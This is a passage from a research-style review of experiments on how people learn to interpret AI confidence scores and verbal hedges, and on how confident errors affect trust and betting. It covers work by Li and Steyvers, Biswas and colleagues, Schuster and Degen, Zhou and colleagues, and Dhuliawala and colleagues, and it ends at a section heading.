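Learners and non-learners started with a similar tendency to believe higher scores. They also adjusted their baseline trust at similar rates, so the non-learners weren't simply inattentive. The two groups differed in how fast they changed their reading of the scores. After a right answer, the learning rate for sensitivity was 0.14 among learners and 0.04 among non-learners. After a wrong answer, the rates were 0.50 and 0.015.

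Suppose a user with a *b* of 0.6 and a *w* of 0.59 sees a wrong answer given with 90% confidence. At the learners' rate, this single error lowers *w* to about −0.37, which makes the user read the scale backwards, while at the non-learners' rate *w* falls only to 0.56.

Non-learners began with a positive average sensitivity and ended with one of 0.01. They apparently stopped believing that high scores were a good sign but didn't go on to treat them as a bad one. This seems at odds with Li and Steyvers' description of them as resistant to changing their initial reading. In everyday use, ending up there would be fairly safe, because a user who ignores a misleading score loses the information in it but avoids being led to the wrong answers.

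The difficulty may have little to do with AI. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments in which people learn how one quantity depends on another, with no advice or trust involved. Increasing relationships tend to be easier to learn than decreasing ones. In one set of experiments, people formed chains in which each person learned from the previous person's answers. The chains tended to end in a rising straight line, even when they started with a falling line or random points. But learners often preserved a falling line for a while, which suggests that they found it plausible.

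A control group could separate the two explanations by predicting the same outcomes from the same numbers under a neutral label, such as a gauge reading. If 44% of that group also failed, it would mean that people have trouble with decreasing relationships in general. If far fewer failed, it would mean that the word "confidence" made the task harder.

### People whose stated beliefs never move

In *The Belief Update Gate* (August 2026), Biswas and colleagues found a different group of apparent non-learners. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the experiment behind their data in full. Each of the 240 participants did ten rounds of grammar checking, ten of travel planning and ten of answering questions about pictures, and could let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on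 travel and 90% on pictures. Participants had to learn how accurate it was at each task, apparently without confidence scores to guide them.

The reanalysis compared models of how each person's stated belief changed over ten rounds. Of the 656 sequences that the reanalysis could classify, 233 (35.5%) were best described by a model in which the belief never changed. Another 26.1% were best described by a model with different learning rates for good and bad news, similar to the separate rates in Li and Steyvers's model. Forty-two people (17.5%) were in the no-change class in all three tasks, and 125 (52.1%) were never in it.

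These labels are rough. With only ten rounds of data, the method favours simple models, and the simplest is the no-change model, a flat line. When the researchers simulated sequences from a known model, the procedure correctly identified the no-change model 60% of the time and most others much less often.

Rounding could explain many unchanged ratings, but it's a weaker explanation for the people whose ratings never changed in all 30 rounds. Their average error was 29.5 points at both the start and end of a task, while everyone else's fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The people who never changed their ratings had also seen outcomes just as far from their stated beliefs. Someone who had privately noticed an error that large would have had good reason to move the slider, unless they had stopped bothering with it.

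Participants' confidence in their own ability didn't predict whether they would be classed as non-updating, and neither did their knowledge of AI, enjoyment of thinking or general tendency to trust automation. Participants changed their ratings more often when the outcome was further from what they had expected, and somewhat more often in the first three rounds of a task (about 37%) than in later rounds (29% to 33%).

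Li and Steyvers's non-learners adjusted their general trust but couldn't work out what the scores meant, while some people in the Biswas experiment showed no sign of adjusting even their general trust. For people like the latter, a good track record might not improve their ratings of an assistant, even if the assistant showed its confidence perfectly well. Ratings mattered in the Biswas experiment because participants who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to let it answer.

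### From the dot task to an everyday assistant

An AI that is wrong half the time is a bad assistant, but its frequent errors help users learn what its confidence scores mean. In 50 rounds it makes about 25 errors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were right 79% of the time on average, and at that rate a user would need about 120 answers to see 25 errors. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the user would need 500. Users of accurate assistants will therefore be slow to learn what low confidence and confident errors look like, because they see few of either.

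The scores in the dot task were also unusually informative. Li and Steyvers (2025) measure informativeness as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50%, the scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and at 100% they separate the two completely. If scores follow the bell curves described earlier, participants needed a value of at least about 94% to reach 87% accuracy. With a value of 70%, the best possible accuracy in the same task would be about 64%, however long people practised. Li and Steyvers found that language models vary widely on this measure, and that accurate models don't always do well on it.

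More informative scores can help a user more than a few extra points of AI accuracy. By the paper's formula, a user who is right 60% of the time alone and knows exactly what each score means would reach about 78% with an AI that is right 70% of the time and scores 85% on this measure. With an AI that is right 75% of the time but scores only 60%, the same user would reach about 75%. In an experiment with 110 people, who this time judged the dots themselves, more informative scores also led to better decisions.

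An assistant's bias may also change with the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports an average stated confidence of 88%, which is 9 points too high. Confidence changed less with difficulty than accuracy did, so the exaggeration grows as questions get harder. A user who has learned to subtract a few points from the stated confidence on easy questions will still trust the assistant too much on hard ones, and no single value of *b* is right for both. In *Learning to Trust*, by contrast, each AI kept the same kind of bias throughout.

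People may also carry what they've learned to tasks where it doesn't apply. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a participant who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both jobs. Here it misled participants because each of them met all three accuracy levels, so good performance in one task meant worse performance, on average, in the remaining tasks. Participants had no way of knowing this. Li and Steyvers used only one task, so it's an open question whether people carry over a learned reading of confidence scores in the same way.

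They also used a single session with immediate feedback. They point out that the experiment can't show whether people remember what they learned, and that learning would probably be harder if the right answer came late or never. Participants also couldn't check the AI's answers independently, though many users can at least sometimes do this.

Finally, participants saw numbers, whereas assistants mostly express doubt in words. Because numbers form a scale, a user who sees an error at 90% can also learn something about 80% and 95%. Phrases such as "I think", "probably" and "as far as I know" have no agreed order or spacing, so a user may have to learn each one separately, from far fewer examples.

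## The same hedge from a confident assistant and from an unsure one

Words such as "might" and "probably" mean different things from different people, and listeners learn how each speaker uses them. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you’re probably going to say*, studied this with short scenes in which a child asks an adult for a gumball of a certain colour. Only the adult can see the machine, and replies with something like "You might get a blue one". Before hearing a particular speaker, participants had quite different expectations of how the speaker would use these words. One thought an adult would prefer "probably" to "might" only when more than 75% of the gumballs were the right colour, while another put the threshold just above 50%.

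In the next experiment, 80 people watched 20 video clips of one adult. They could see the machine too, so they knew the true odds behind each reply. A cautious speaker said "might" when the odds were 60% and kept "probably" for 90%. A confident speaker said "probably" at 60% and "might" at 25%. Afterwards, participants expected "might" from the cautious speaker at 60% and "probably" from the confident one. They could have based this only on which word each speaker used more often, so Schuster and Degen ran the experiment again with 25 clips in which both words were equally common, and the expectations still differed.

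Another 80 people saw those 25 clips, heard the speaker's phrases again and divided ten coins among nine machines to show which one they thought the speaker was looking at. They took "might" and "probably" to mean lower odds when the confident speaker said them. The test statistics imply differences of about 1.3 standard deviations for "might" and 0.9 for "probably", which are large effects for 25 clips.

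### Thresholds and preferences

Schuster and Degen explain the shift with a model in which listeners learn a speaker's thresholds and preferences. The threshold for a phrase is the probability above which the speaker considers it true. Preferences matter because some people avoid a phrase even where it would fit. Schuster and Degen illustrate this with three imaginary speakers.

| Speaker | "Probably" is true above | "Almost certainly" is true above | What "probably" suggests |
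|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 60% to 90% |
| B | 75% | 95% | 75% to 95% |
| C | 75% | 95%, but C avoids the phrase | 75% to 100% |

Someone who hears B say "probably" can infer that the probability is below 95%, because B would otherwise have said "almost certainly". They can't infer this when C says "probably".

In the model, a speaker who knows the odds picks each phrase with a probability proportional to

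exp(*λ* × (ln *I* − *c*)).

Here *c* is the speaker's reluctance to use the phrase, *λ* is how consistently the speaker picks the best phrase, and *I* is how informative the phrase is. If the listener starts with no idea of the probability, *I* is 1 / (1 − threshold) wherever the phrase is true. "Might", with a threshold of 10%, is true over 90% of the scale, and "probably", with a threshold of 60%, is true over 40%, so "probably" is 2.25 times as informative. With the *λ* that Schuster and Degen estimated (2.21) and equal reluctance, a speaker who sees a probability of 70% is about six times as likely to say "probably" as "might". The listener uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability from the phrase, and each clip also changes the listener's beliefs about the speaker's thresholds and preferences.

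Schuster and Degen compared versions of the model on the coin experiment. A version that learned nothing from the clips explained 66% of the variation in average responses. Versions that learned only thresholds or only preferences each explained about 89%, and one that learned both explained 93%. In a companion paper, *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, they found that listeners can form separate expectations for different speakers, so someone who uses two AI assistants might be able to learn each one's style separately.

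Users should take much longer to learn an assistant's style than participants took to learn a speaker's. A single clip showed participants that the speaker's "might" meant a 60% chance. A user sees only whether a hedged answer was right, and needs about 90 such answers to estimate a 60% success rate to within ten percentage points.

### "Pretty sure" from two AI agents

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, tested whether an AI agent's usual level of confidence affects how people respond to its moderately confident phrases. Fifty people went through the same 30 geography questions with each of two agents. The confident agent used 10 emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain it's…", and 20 moderate ones, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…". The unsure agent used 20 moderate phrases and 10 weak ones, such as "It could be…".

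Participants saw only the beginning of each reply, not the answer itself, and chose either to rely on the agent or to look the answer up later. Relying on the agent earned a point if the agent was right and lost one if it was wrong, while looking the answer up scored nothing.

| Phrase | Reliance on the confident agent | Reliance on the unsure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | 95.2% | not used |
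| Moderate | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Weak | not used | 9.6% |

Participants therefore relied on moderate phrases five percentage points less often when the confident agent used them. The text of the paper's October 2024 version gives the rates as 49% and 54%, while its table shows different rates with the same gap. The version that Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published covers nine studies with 450 participants, and its abstract again lists previous interactions among the factors that substantially influence reliance.

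The evidence for the five-point gap is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The significance test appears to treat 1,000 resamplings of the data as independent observations. Working backwards from the test result gives a gap only about twice its standard error, although a within-participant comparison might be more precise.

Some phrases showed much larger gaps: 20 points for "I'm pretty sure it's…", 18 for "I think it's…" and 15 for "It's likely it's…". These are the largest gaps among many phrases, so chance has probably exaggerated them. Zhou and colleagues also found that reliance rose most for the phrases that people had relied on least with the confident agent. Chance would produce some of that pattern too, since a phrase that scores low by chance with one agent will tend to score higher with the other.

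### Contrast without feedback

Zhou and colleagues describe no feedback between rounds, and participants never saw the agents' answers, so they couldn't have discovered that one agent's "pretty sure" was more accurate than the other's. They could learn only which phrases each agent used. "Pretty sure" was among the weakest phrases the confident agent used and among the strongest the unsure agent used.

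Schuster and Degen's model predicts a shift in this direction. Someone who has heard an agent say "I'm certain" can infer from "I'm pretty sure" that it isn't certain this time. An agent that never says "certain" resembles speaker C, so it might say "pretty sure" even when another agent would sound certain. Their first experiment also shows that the available alternatives affect how people interpret a hedge before they have learned a speaker's habits. Participants thought "might" suited a wider range of odds when the other option was a plain "You'll get a blue one" than when it was "You'll probably get a blue one".

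Another possible explanation is that participants wanted to accept a reasonable share of each agent's answers, and the unsure agent's moderate phrases were the best it offered. They would then have relied on those phrases more without thinking the answers more likely to be right. Asking participants how likely each answer was to be right would separate the two explanations. It would also help to know whether the gap grew over the 30 questions, which the averages don't show.

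The effect is small compared with that of the words themselves. Participants relied on the confident agent's emphatic phrases over 40 percentage points more often than on its moderate ones. The subject of the question mattered at least as much as the agent's style. In another of the experiments, participants relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time in college mathematics and 49.6% of the time in law.

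### The unsure agent's reputation

Participants thought less of the unsure agent even though they relied slightly more on its moderate phrases. They rated its competence at 2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the confident agent, and 39.8% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent. Since participants had no evidence of either agent's accuracy, these judgments came from the phrasing, as the confidence heuristic predicts.

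The ratings match reliance more closely when all 30 questions are counted. By the figures in the table, participants relied on the confident agent about 67% of the time and on the unsure one about 41%. Someone who takes the agents' words roughly at face value has good reason to prefer the one that gives a usable answer more often. So a developer who makes an assistant hedge more honestly could lose users before they learn that the hedges are useful.

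Training can build a similar preference into assistants. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined human judgments that developers use to train language models. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A reward model scores possible answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. One trained on these judgments gave plain statements an average of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

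### Five confident errors at the start of a game

*Relying on the Unreliable* also includes a 50-round game in which people did find out after each round how their decision had turned out. An AI agent named Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries, and half its answers were wrong. Participants saw each full answer and chose whether to rely on it or look it up. The scoring was the same as in the experiment with two agents.

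Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 people for each of three versions of an assistant called Marvin. The calibrated version always sounded confident when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. During the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version gave five wrong answers confidently, and the underconfident version hedged five right answers. All three versions were calibrated for the last 30 rounds.

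Participants using the calibrated Marvin responded more strongly to its phrases over time. Their reliance on confident answers rose from 94% in the first 20 rounds to 99% later, while their reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% to about 1%. Overall, they made the right decision 97% of the time.

Five confident errors harmed people's decisions for longer than five needless hedges did. The overconfident group made the right decision 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 86% in the last 30. The underconfident group started lower, at 66%, but reached 98%. Over the last 30 rounds, the overconfident group averaged about four wrong decisions per person, compared with fewer than one in the underconfident group.

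Anyone who accepted every confident answer and rejected every hedged one would have made five mistakes in the first 20 rounds of either version and none after that. Even while Marvin was overconfident, about two thirds of its confident answers were right, so accepting them still earned points on average. The overconfident group seems to have stayed cautious after the overconfidence ended. Participants could not have known that it had ended, and lasting caution helped in the dot task, where the AI's exaggeration was constant.

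The confident errors also affected how people treated hedges. Every hedged answer was wrong. The overconfident group relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in what Zhou and colleagues call the control setting. That 3% is close to the calibrated group's average. In a separate test without feedback, people relied on hedged answers about 10% of the time. So the confident errors may have kept participants from learning to reject hedged answers, without making those answers more attractive than they were at first.

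Hedged answers probably explain only a minority of the later mistakes. If half of the last 30 answers were hedged and participants still relied on 9% of the hedged ones, those cases would make up about a third of the group's wrong decisions. The rest would come from participants rejecting correct answers that Marvin gave confidently.

The scoring may help explain why one group recovered and the other didn't. Once Marvin's hedges became reliable, participants who had learned to accept some hedged answers lost a point each time they accepted one, which gave them a strong reason to stop. Participants who had learned to reject some confident answers scored zero each time, which is easier to overlook than a loss. Similarly, people who stop relying on an assistant in everyday use may not notice the good answers they miss.

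The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who weren't trying. That could also have removed some of the people whose scores suffered most from the confident errors. The game is therefore better evidence that early overconfidence has a lasting effect than of how large that effect is.

### What a model's hedges can teach

Marvin's phrases were a far better guide to whether it was right than those of the models that supplied them. Zhou and colleagues collected the phrases in 2023 from nine models, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2. When asked to show their certainty or explain their reasoning, these models were right in 53% of emphatic answers and 32% of hedged ones. In the last 30 rounds of the game, Marvin was right in all of its emphatic answers and none of its hedged ones. Users of a real assistant would therefore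 need to see many more answers to learn how much its hedges mean.

Without special instructions, only about 5% of the models' answers contained any phrase about confidence. People who got no feedback relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so an assistant that mostly speaks plainly probably comes across as confident. If the contrast effect in *REL-A.I* extends to plain statements, an occasional "I think" from such an assistant should reduce people's reliance more than the same words from one that hedges constantly.

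More recent research has focused more on how models use hedges than on how people adapt to them. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) concluded that the phrases models use to express confidence are unreliable. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) measured the internal confidence behind each phrase and found that it changed with the task and its difficulty. The confidence levels behind different phrases were also poorly separated. In larger models, the level behind each phrase was more stable, but the levels were no easier to tell apart.

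The models partly kept the same ranking of phrases from task to task. A user may therefore be able to learn that an assistant's "probably" is a better sign than its "possibly" and apply this to a new subject, even if the confidence behind each phrase changes. However, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes models' hedges as frequently miscalibrated and sometimes out of line with what people expect.

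Experience with human speakers can mislead users. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people hedge to be polite or to protect their credibility as well as to express doubt, and that users may assume a language model has similar motives. Hedging conventions also vary between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found high reliance on confident phrasing in every language it tested, though the degree varied by language. Someone who switches languages with the same assistant may therefore have to relearn what its hedges mean.

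## Confident errors in a sixty-round betting game

Dhuliawala and colleagues ran what was probably the first experiment designed to study how confident errors affect trust over a long run of answers. They expressed the AI's confidence as percentages instead of phrases. Five confident errors in a row lowered people's bets for the rest of the session, while a single one had no clear effect.

### The game

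The game had 297 players in nine groups. In each of 60 rounds, a player saw a question, an answer from a simulated question-answering system and the system's confidence. The player judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgment and then learned the outcome. In the paper's example, the system is 91% confident, and the player bets 8 cents that it is right and wins 8 cents. If the player had judged wrongly, they would have lost 8 cents. A session took 6.7 minutes on average.

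The researchers first tried real trivia questions, but some players looked up the answers to win more money. They then had ChatGPT invent unanswerable questions, each with two plausible answers, and counted one answer as correct, so players had little except the confidence score to judge the answers by. In *trust intervention*, the dataset they released, one player sees Benjamin Hartwell named as the author of a novel called "The Midnight Sonata", which counts as wrong, while another sees Emily Chambers, which counts as right.

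| Type of round | The answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (70% of the time) | Right | 45% to 85% |
| Ordinary (30% of the time) | Wrong | 20% to 55% |
| Confident error | Wrong | 70% to 100% |
| Underconfident correct answer | Right | 10% to 40% |

The system picked each score at random from the range shown. In ordinary rounds, answers scored above 55% were therefore always right, and those below 45% were always wrong. About two thirds of the answers between those values were right. The best strategy was to accept every answer scored 45% or higher, which gives the correct verdict about 91% of the time.

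Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary rounds calibrated, meaning only that the system's confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. In the stricter sense, the system was badly calibrated, since answers given at 70% confidence were right every time. The published ranges imply an average gap of about 27 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. The paper reports this kind of gap as 0.29%, which looks like a proportion of 0.29 with a percent sign added by mistake. The figure was almost the same in every group, so a standard measure of calibration barely reflects the errors that players reacted to.

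The control group of 39 people played 60 ordinary rounds. A second group of 30 played 10 ordinary rounds, then five in which the AI was confidently wrong, then 45 more ordinary rounds. For a third group of 40, the AI was correct but underconfident in those five rounds.

### Lower bets and lower earnings

The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the group that saw confident errors bet 5. These figures are rounded, and more precise ones in the same paper give a difference of 1.2 to 1.5 cents. Verdicts were correct 89% of the time in the control group and 78% in the confident-error group. The 78% probably includes the five errors, because the group did better than 78% both before and after round 40.

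After the five unusual rounds, players earned 5.2 cents a round in the control group, 4.2 after underconfident correct answers and 4.0 after confident errors. The two kinds of miscalibration reduced earnings by almost the same amount, although underconfident correct answers lowered bets much less. Players who saw those answers bet nearly as much as the control group but earned a fifth less, so they must have given worse verdicts or placed their larger bets on the wrong ones. They had seen five correct answers with scores that had previously indicated wrong answers, and may have hesitated over low scores afterwards.

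Bets in this group also depended on more than the system's accuracy. The players saw five right answers in a row, so they had more reason than the control group to think the system was accurate. They still bet less than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. They were betting on their own verdicts, and five misleading scores gave them reason to doubt those verdicts.

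Groups of 30 or 40 people can differ by luck, for instance if one has more timid gamblers. The researchers therefore also compared players with their own earlier bets, using an interrupted time series. This method estimates how a person's bets were already changing over the rounds, and then how far the later bets lie above or below that trend. In simplified form, the equation is

bet in round *t* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *t* + *β*₂ × (1 after round 15, otherwise 0).

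Here *β*₀ is the starting level, *β*₁ is the trend and *β*₂ is the shift after the errors. The full model also allows for each bet resembling the few before it. It estimated a drop of 1.4 cents after the errors, close to the difference between the groups.

*The performance of interrupted time series designs* describes a common version of the method that also estimates a change in slope after the event. Dhuliawala and colleagues' equation has no slope-change term, so their estimate of 1.4 cents is a single average over all 45 later rounds and does not show whether bets were recovering during them.

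### How many errors it takes

Other groups saw one, three, seven or nine confident errors, always starting in round 11. The drop below comes from the time-series estimate. The earnings figures cover only the rounds from about round 20 onward, so the control group's figure differs slightly from the one above.

| Confident errors | People | Drop in bets | Average bet, to round 40 / later | Correct verdicts, to round 40 / later | Earnings per round |
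|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – | 6.6¢ / 6.8¢ | 92% / 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 27 | 0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ / 6.4¢ | 87% / 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 39 | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ / 5.9¢ | 84% / 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 30 | 1.4¢ | 5.4¢ / 5.3¢ | 86% / 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 30 | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ / 5.5¢ | 80% / 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 30 | 0.9¢ | 5.6¢ / 5.8¢ | 72% / 84% | 2.9¢ |

These results don't support the claim that one confident error ruins trust. The best estimate of its effect is a drop of half a cent, or about 8% of a typical bet, and a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (*p* = 0.24). But the group was small, so the result doesn't show that one error is harmless. Working back from the *p*-value gives a range of plausible effects from a drop of about 1.3 cents to a rise of about 0.3 cents. Even the largest drop in that range would have left players betting more than 5 cents.

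Three was the smallest number of errors with a statistically reliable effect. The estimated effects of one, three and five errors rise fairly smoothly, so three isn't necessarily a threshold, and a larger group might have shown a reliable effect after one error.

The effect of one AI error is easy to overstate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, examined what people did after they barely changed a very strongly held view that an AI had contradicted, which suggests that they saw the advice as an obvious mistake. On the next task, they moved 3.6 points towards the AI's recommendation, compared with 7.1 points in other cases. Adjusting for the person, the round and the advice on the new task shrank the difference from 3.5 points to 0.7, so much of the raw difference reflected who these people were and which tasks they faced. Dhuliawala and colleagues guard against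 the same problem by comparing players with their own earlier bets.

Beyond five errors, the drop in bets gets smaller while earnings keep falling. The differences between 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 cents could be chance, but another plausible explanation is that players could win money during a long run of confident errors by betting that the system was wrong. One player in *trust intervention* lost 8 and 10 cents on the first two confident errors, then bet against the system on the next three and won each time. Someone who discovers this strategy in a run of nine has no reason to bet less. It stops working when the run ends, because high scores again indicate correct answers. This would explain why the group with nine errors still gave wrong verdicts in 16% of rounds after round 40, twice the control group's rate.

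### Two kinds of recovery

Average bets showed no sign of recovering relative to the control group, although the paper's abstract describes recovery as very slow. After five errors, the shortfall was 1.2 cents up to round 40 and 1.5 cents after it. It didn't narrow in any of the other groups either.

Players got better at judging when the system was right. Those who had seen five errors were 6 percentage points less accurate than the control group up to round 40 and 2 points less accurate after that. The gap fell from 12 points to 6 for players who had seen seven errors, and from 20 to 8 for those who had seen nine. In the group that had seen three errors, however, it grew from 8 points to 10.

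Some of this improvement may be an artefact of when the earlier period starts. The paper doesn't make clear whether it starts at round 1 or after the last error. If it starts at round 1, it includes the confident errors, which lower accuracy in that period, most of all in the groups that saw the most errors. Verdicts would then seem to improve later even if players had learned nothing. The figures for the last 20 rounds don't have this problem, and in those rounds the group with five errors gave correct verdicts 90% of the time, close to the control group's 92% and the 91% that the best strategy would achieve.

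By the end, these players interpreted the scores about as well as people who had never seen a confident error, but they staked 22% less on their verdicts. If the size of a bet is unrelated to whether the verdict is correct, smaller bets account for roughly five sixths of the group's lost earnings in those rounds. After nine errors, worse verdicts account for more than half of the loss. Measuring only stakes would have made nine errors look less damaging than five.

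In the geography question game with Marvin, an assistant that expressed confidence in words, players also made worse decisions well after five confident errors. In other tasks, people have recovered much faster. The 45 rounds after the errors in the betting game took only about five minutes, so "long-term" is a strong word for what the experiment measured. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that people often use real systems in bursts, and that the gaps might dampen trust or mistrust.

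### From mathematics to trivia and back

The researchers also tested whether errors on one subject lower trust on another. Two groups of 31 people played with a mix of trivia and mathematics questions, each labelled with its subject. One group saw confident errors only on trivia and the other only on mathematics.

Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, and both drops were statistically significant. More than half of the mistrust therefore carried over to the subject without errors. Players still distinguished between the subjects, betting an average of 5.0 cents on the one with the errors and 5.4 cents on the other. The study reports no control group that saw mixed questions without errors, so these estimates depend on the time-series method alone.

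Other research has found that a single answer has less effect on what people expect of a model on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its response to a different question and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers had to search for pairs that would change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgments across 79 kinds of task.

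The number of errors may explain part of the difference, since five wrong answers are much stronger evidence than one. The confidence scores probably matter too. A wrong answer about geometry gives little information about how well a system knows fictional novelists, but if it was given with 94% confidence, it also suggests that the system's 94% can't be relied on, and the same scale appears next to every answer. If one faulty process produces all the scores, it is sensible to become more cautious on every subject.

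Trusting a system less on other subjects after it fails on one would be a mistake if the fault were confined to that one. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that some recent systems pass different tasks to different specialised models behind a single interface. A user who sees only the interface can't tell whether the model that failed on mathematics will also answer the next trivia question.

### What predicts the next bet

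Dhuliawala and colleagues trained several statistical models to predict whether a player would accept the system's answer and how much the player would bet. They trained the models on some players' rounds and tested them on other players' rounds.

| Information used | Correct predictions of acceptance | Average error in predicting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same guess every time) | 69.2% | 3.2¢ |
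| Current confidence score only | 81.8% | 2.9¢ |
| Score plus a summary of the player's history | 82.8% | 2.0¢ |
| Score and history, read in order by a neural network | 85.0% | 1.8¢ |

A player's history improved predictions of how much they would bet far more than predictions of whether they would accept an answer. The current score alone was nearly enough to predict acceptance. It predicted the size of the bet hardly better than guessing, and adding the player's history cut the error by almost a third. In the model that used a summary of the history, the player's average previous bet accounted for 63% of the predictive importance and the current score for 31%.

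The researchers conclude that interaction history is key to predicting trust, but we would also expect their result if people simply differ in how they gamble. One control player in *trust intervention* bet the full 10 cents in every round from the seventh to the sixtieth, regardless of the score or what happened in the previous round. A model could use this player's average bet to predict the next one perfectly, without any information about trust. A fairer test would give the model each player's average from the first ten rounds and measure how much the later history improves its predictions.

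There is some evidence that reading a player's history in order adds information that a summary misses. The neural network's internal record of a player changed sharply around the miscalibrated rounds, and more for confident errors than for underconfident correct answers. But reading the history in order improved the prediction of bets by only 0.2 cents over using a summary.

### Would a rational learner bet less?

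A player who cared only about average winnings would always bet 10 cents. A bet of *B* cents on a verdict with probability *q* of being correct wins

*B* × (2*q* − 1)

cents on average. This is never negative for a player who picks the more likely verdict, so the largest bet is always at least as good as a smaller one. At 92% accuracy, the control group could have won about 8.4 cents a round by always betting the maximum, and it won 5.3. Even players who saw no confident errors were therefore more cautious than this standard requires, presumably because they disliked losing money. A more realistic rational learner would follow the evidence and bet more when surer.

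The belief-updating formula that Biswas and colleagues used can show how such a learner would react. Suppose the learner keeps a separate record for answers given with at least 70% confidence and starts out believing that 80% of them are right, a belief that carries the weight of ten observations. In ordinary rounds, such an answer appears about one time in four and is always right. If the learner sees the average number of these answers, their belief changes as follows.

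| Belief that an answer at 70% or more is right | After round 10 | After round 15 | After round 40 | After round 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five confident errors | 84% | 60% | 71% | 76% |
| No confident errors | 84% | 86% | 90% | 92% |

The five errors lower this learner's belief by 24 percentage points, and at the end of the game it is still 8 points below its earlier level. Recovery is slow because high scores are too rare in ordinary rounds for a few minutes of good performance to outweigh the errors. Lower bets and slow recovery after five confident errors are therefore not signs of overreaction.

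The exact figures depend on the starting belief and its weight, neither of which the betting game measured. Biswas and colleagues estimated the weight by asking people, before each task, what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Asking the same two questions in the betting game would have allowed a proper comparison between each player and a rational learner.

It is less clear that rational learning explains the full drop. Only about 26% of ordinary answers had scores of 70% or more, so a learner who distrusted only those would bet normally in about three-quarters of rounds. Suppose the control group bet the full 10 cents on these high-scoring answers and the learner's bets shrank in proportion to 2*q* − 1. The learner's average bet over the last 20 rounds would then be about 1.1 cents below the control group's, while the observed gap was 1.5 cents. With 30 people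 in the group, a difference of 0.4 cents could easily be chance. But these assumptions favor the rational-learning explanation, and the paper reports differences across confidence levels, which suggests that players became more cautious about other scores too.

Wider caution could also be rational. If the system had still been right 70% of the time, the probability of five wrong answers in a row would have been about 0.24%. A sensible player would suspect that something had broken, and might reasonably expect it to break again. But that suspicion should fade as ordinary rounds accumulate, and players had a further reason to bet more because they won nine out of ten bets in the last 20 rounds. Their low stakes despite these results are the experiment's best evidence that their loss of trust went beyond what they had learned about the scores.

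### How far the errors stood out

The confident errors were unusual for their high scores as well as for being wrong. In ordinary rounds, no wrong answer had a score above 55% and no answer at all had one above 85%, but half of the range for confident errors is above 85%. After ten ordinary rounds, the highest score a typical player had seen was about 80%, so the first confident error had roughly a two in three chance of having the highest score so far.

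The player who learned to bet against the system had seen no score above 61% before the errors, which had scores of 72%, 94%, 82%, 86% and 93%. Over the next 15 rounds, this player accepted all six answers with scores above 65%, all of them correct, but bet an average of only 5 cents on them. The player bet the full 10 cents on three answers with scores of 49% to 55%. One player's bets are weak evidence, but they are consistent with having come to distrust high scores in particular.

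A player who noticed that scores above 85% had only ever come with errors could have treated those scores separately, as a warning sign. By the same formula, their belief in answers scored between 70% and 85% would drop only to about 70% and climb back to about 83% by round 60. The novelty of the high scores could therefore either increase or limit the loss of trust, because it makes the errors more memorable but also helps an attentive player separate them from other answers. An assistant that often states 95% and is usually right would offer no such clue when it was wrong.

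Novelty also complicates the finding that people forgive underconfident correct answers more readily than confident errors, because the confident errors were further from what players had learned to expect. Half of the score range for the confident errors lies outside the usual scores, compared with a third for the underconfident answers. The confident errors averaged 85%, about 48 points above the average for an ordinary wrong answer, while the underconfident answers were 40 points below the average for an ordinary right one. The group shown confident errors also saw five wrong answers in a row, while the other group saw five right ones.

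No group saw five wrong answers in a row with ordinary scores of 20% to 55%, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the high confidence and how much from the run of wrong answers.

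## Errors early and late in a series of AI advice

In the betting game, the confident errors always began in round 11, so the results can't show whether such errors would reduce trust more at the very start or near the end. Other experiments have varied when an AI's errors occur. Those that follow people from case to case tend to find that early errors reduce trust more, while some that compare overall trust ratings find that late errors do.

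### Fourteen legal cases

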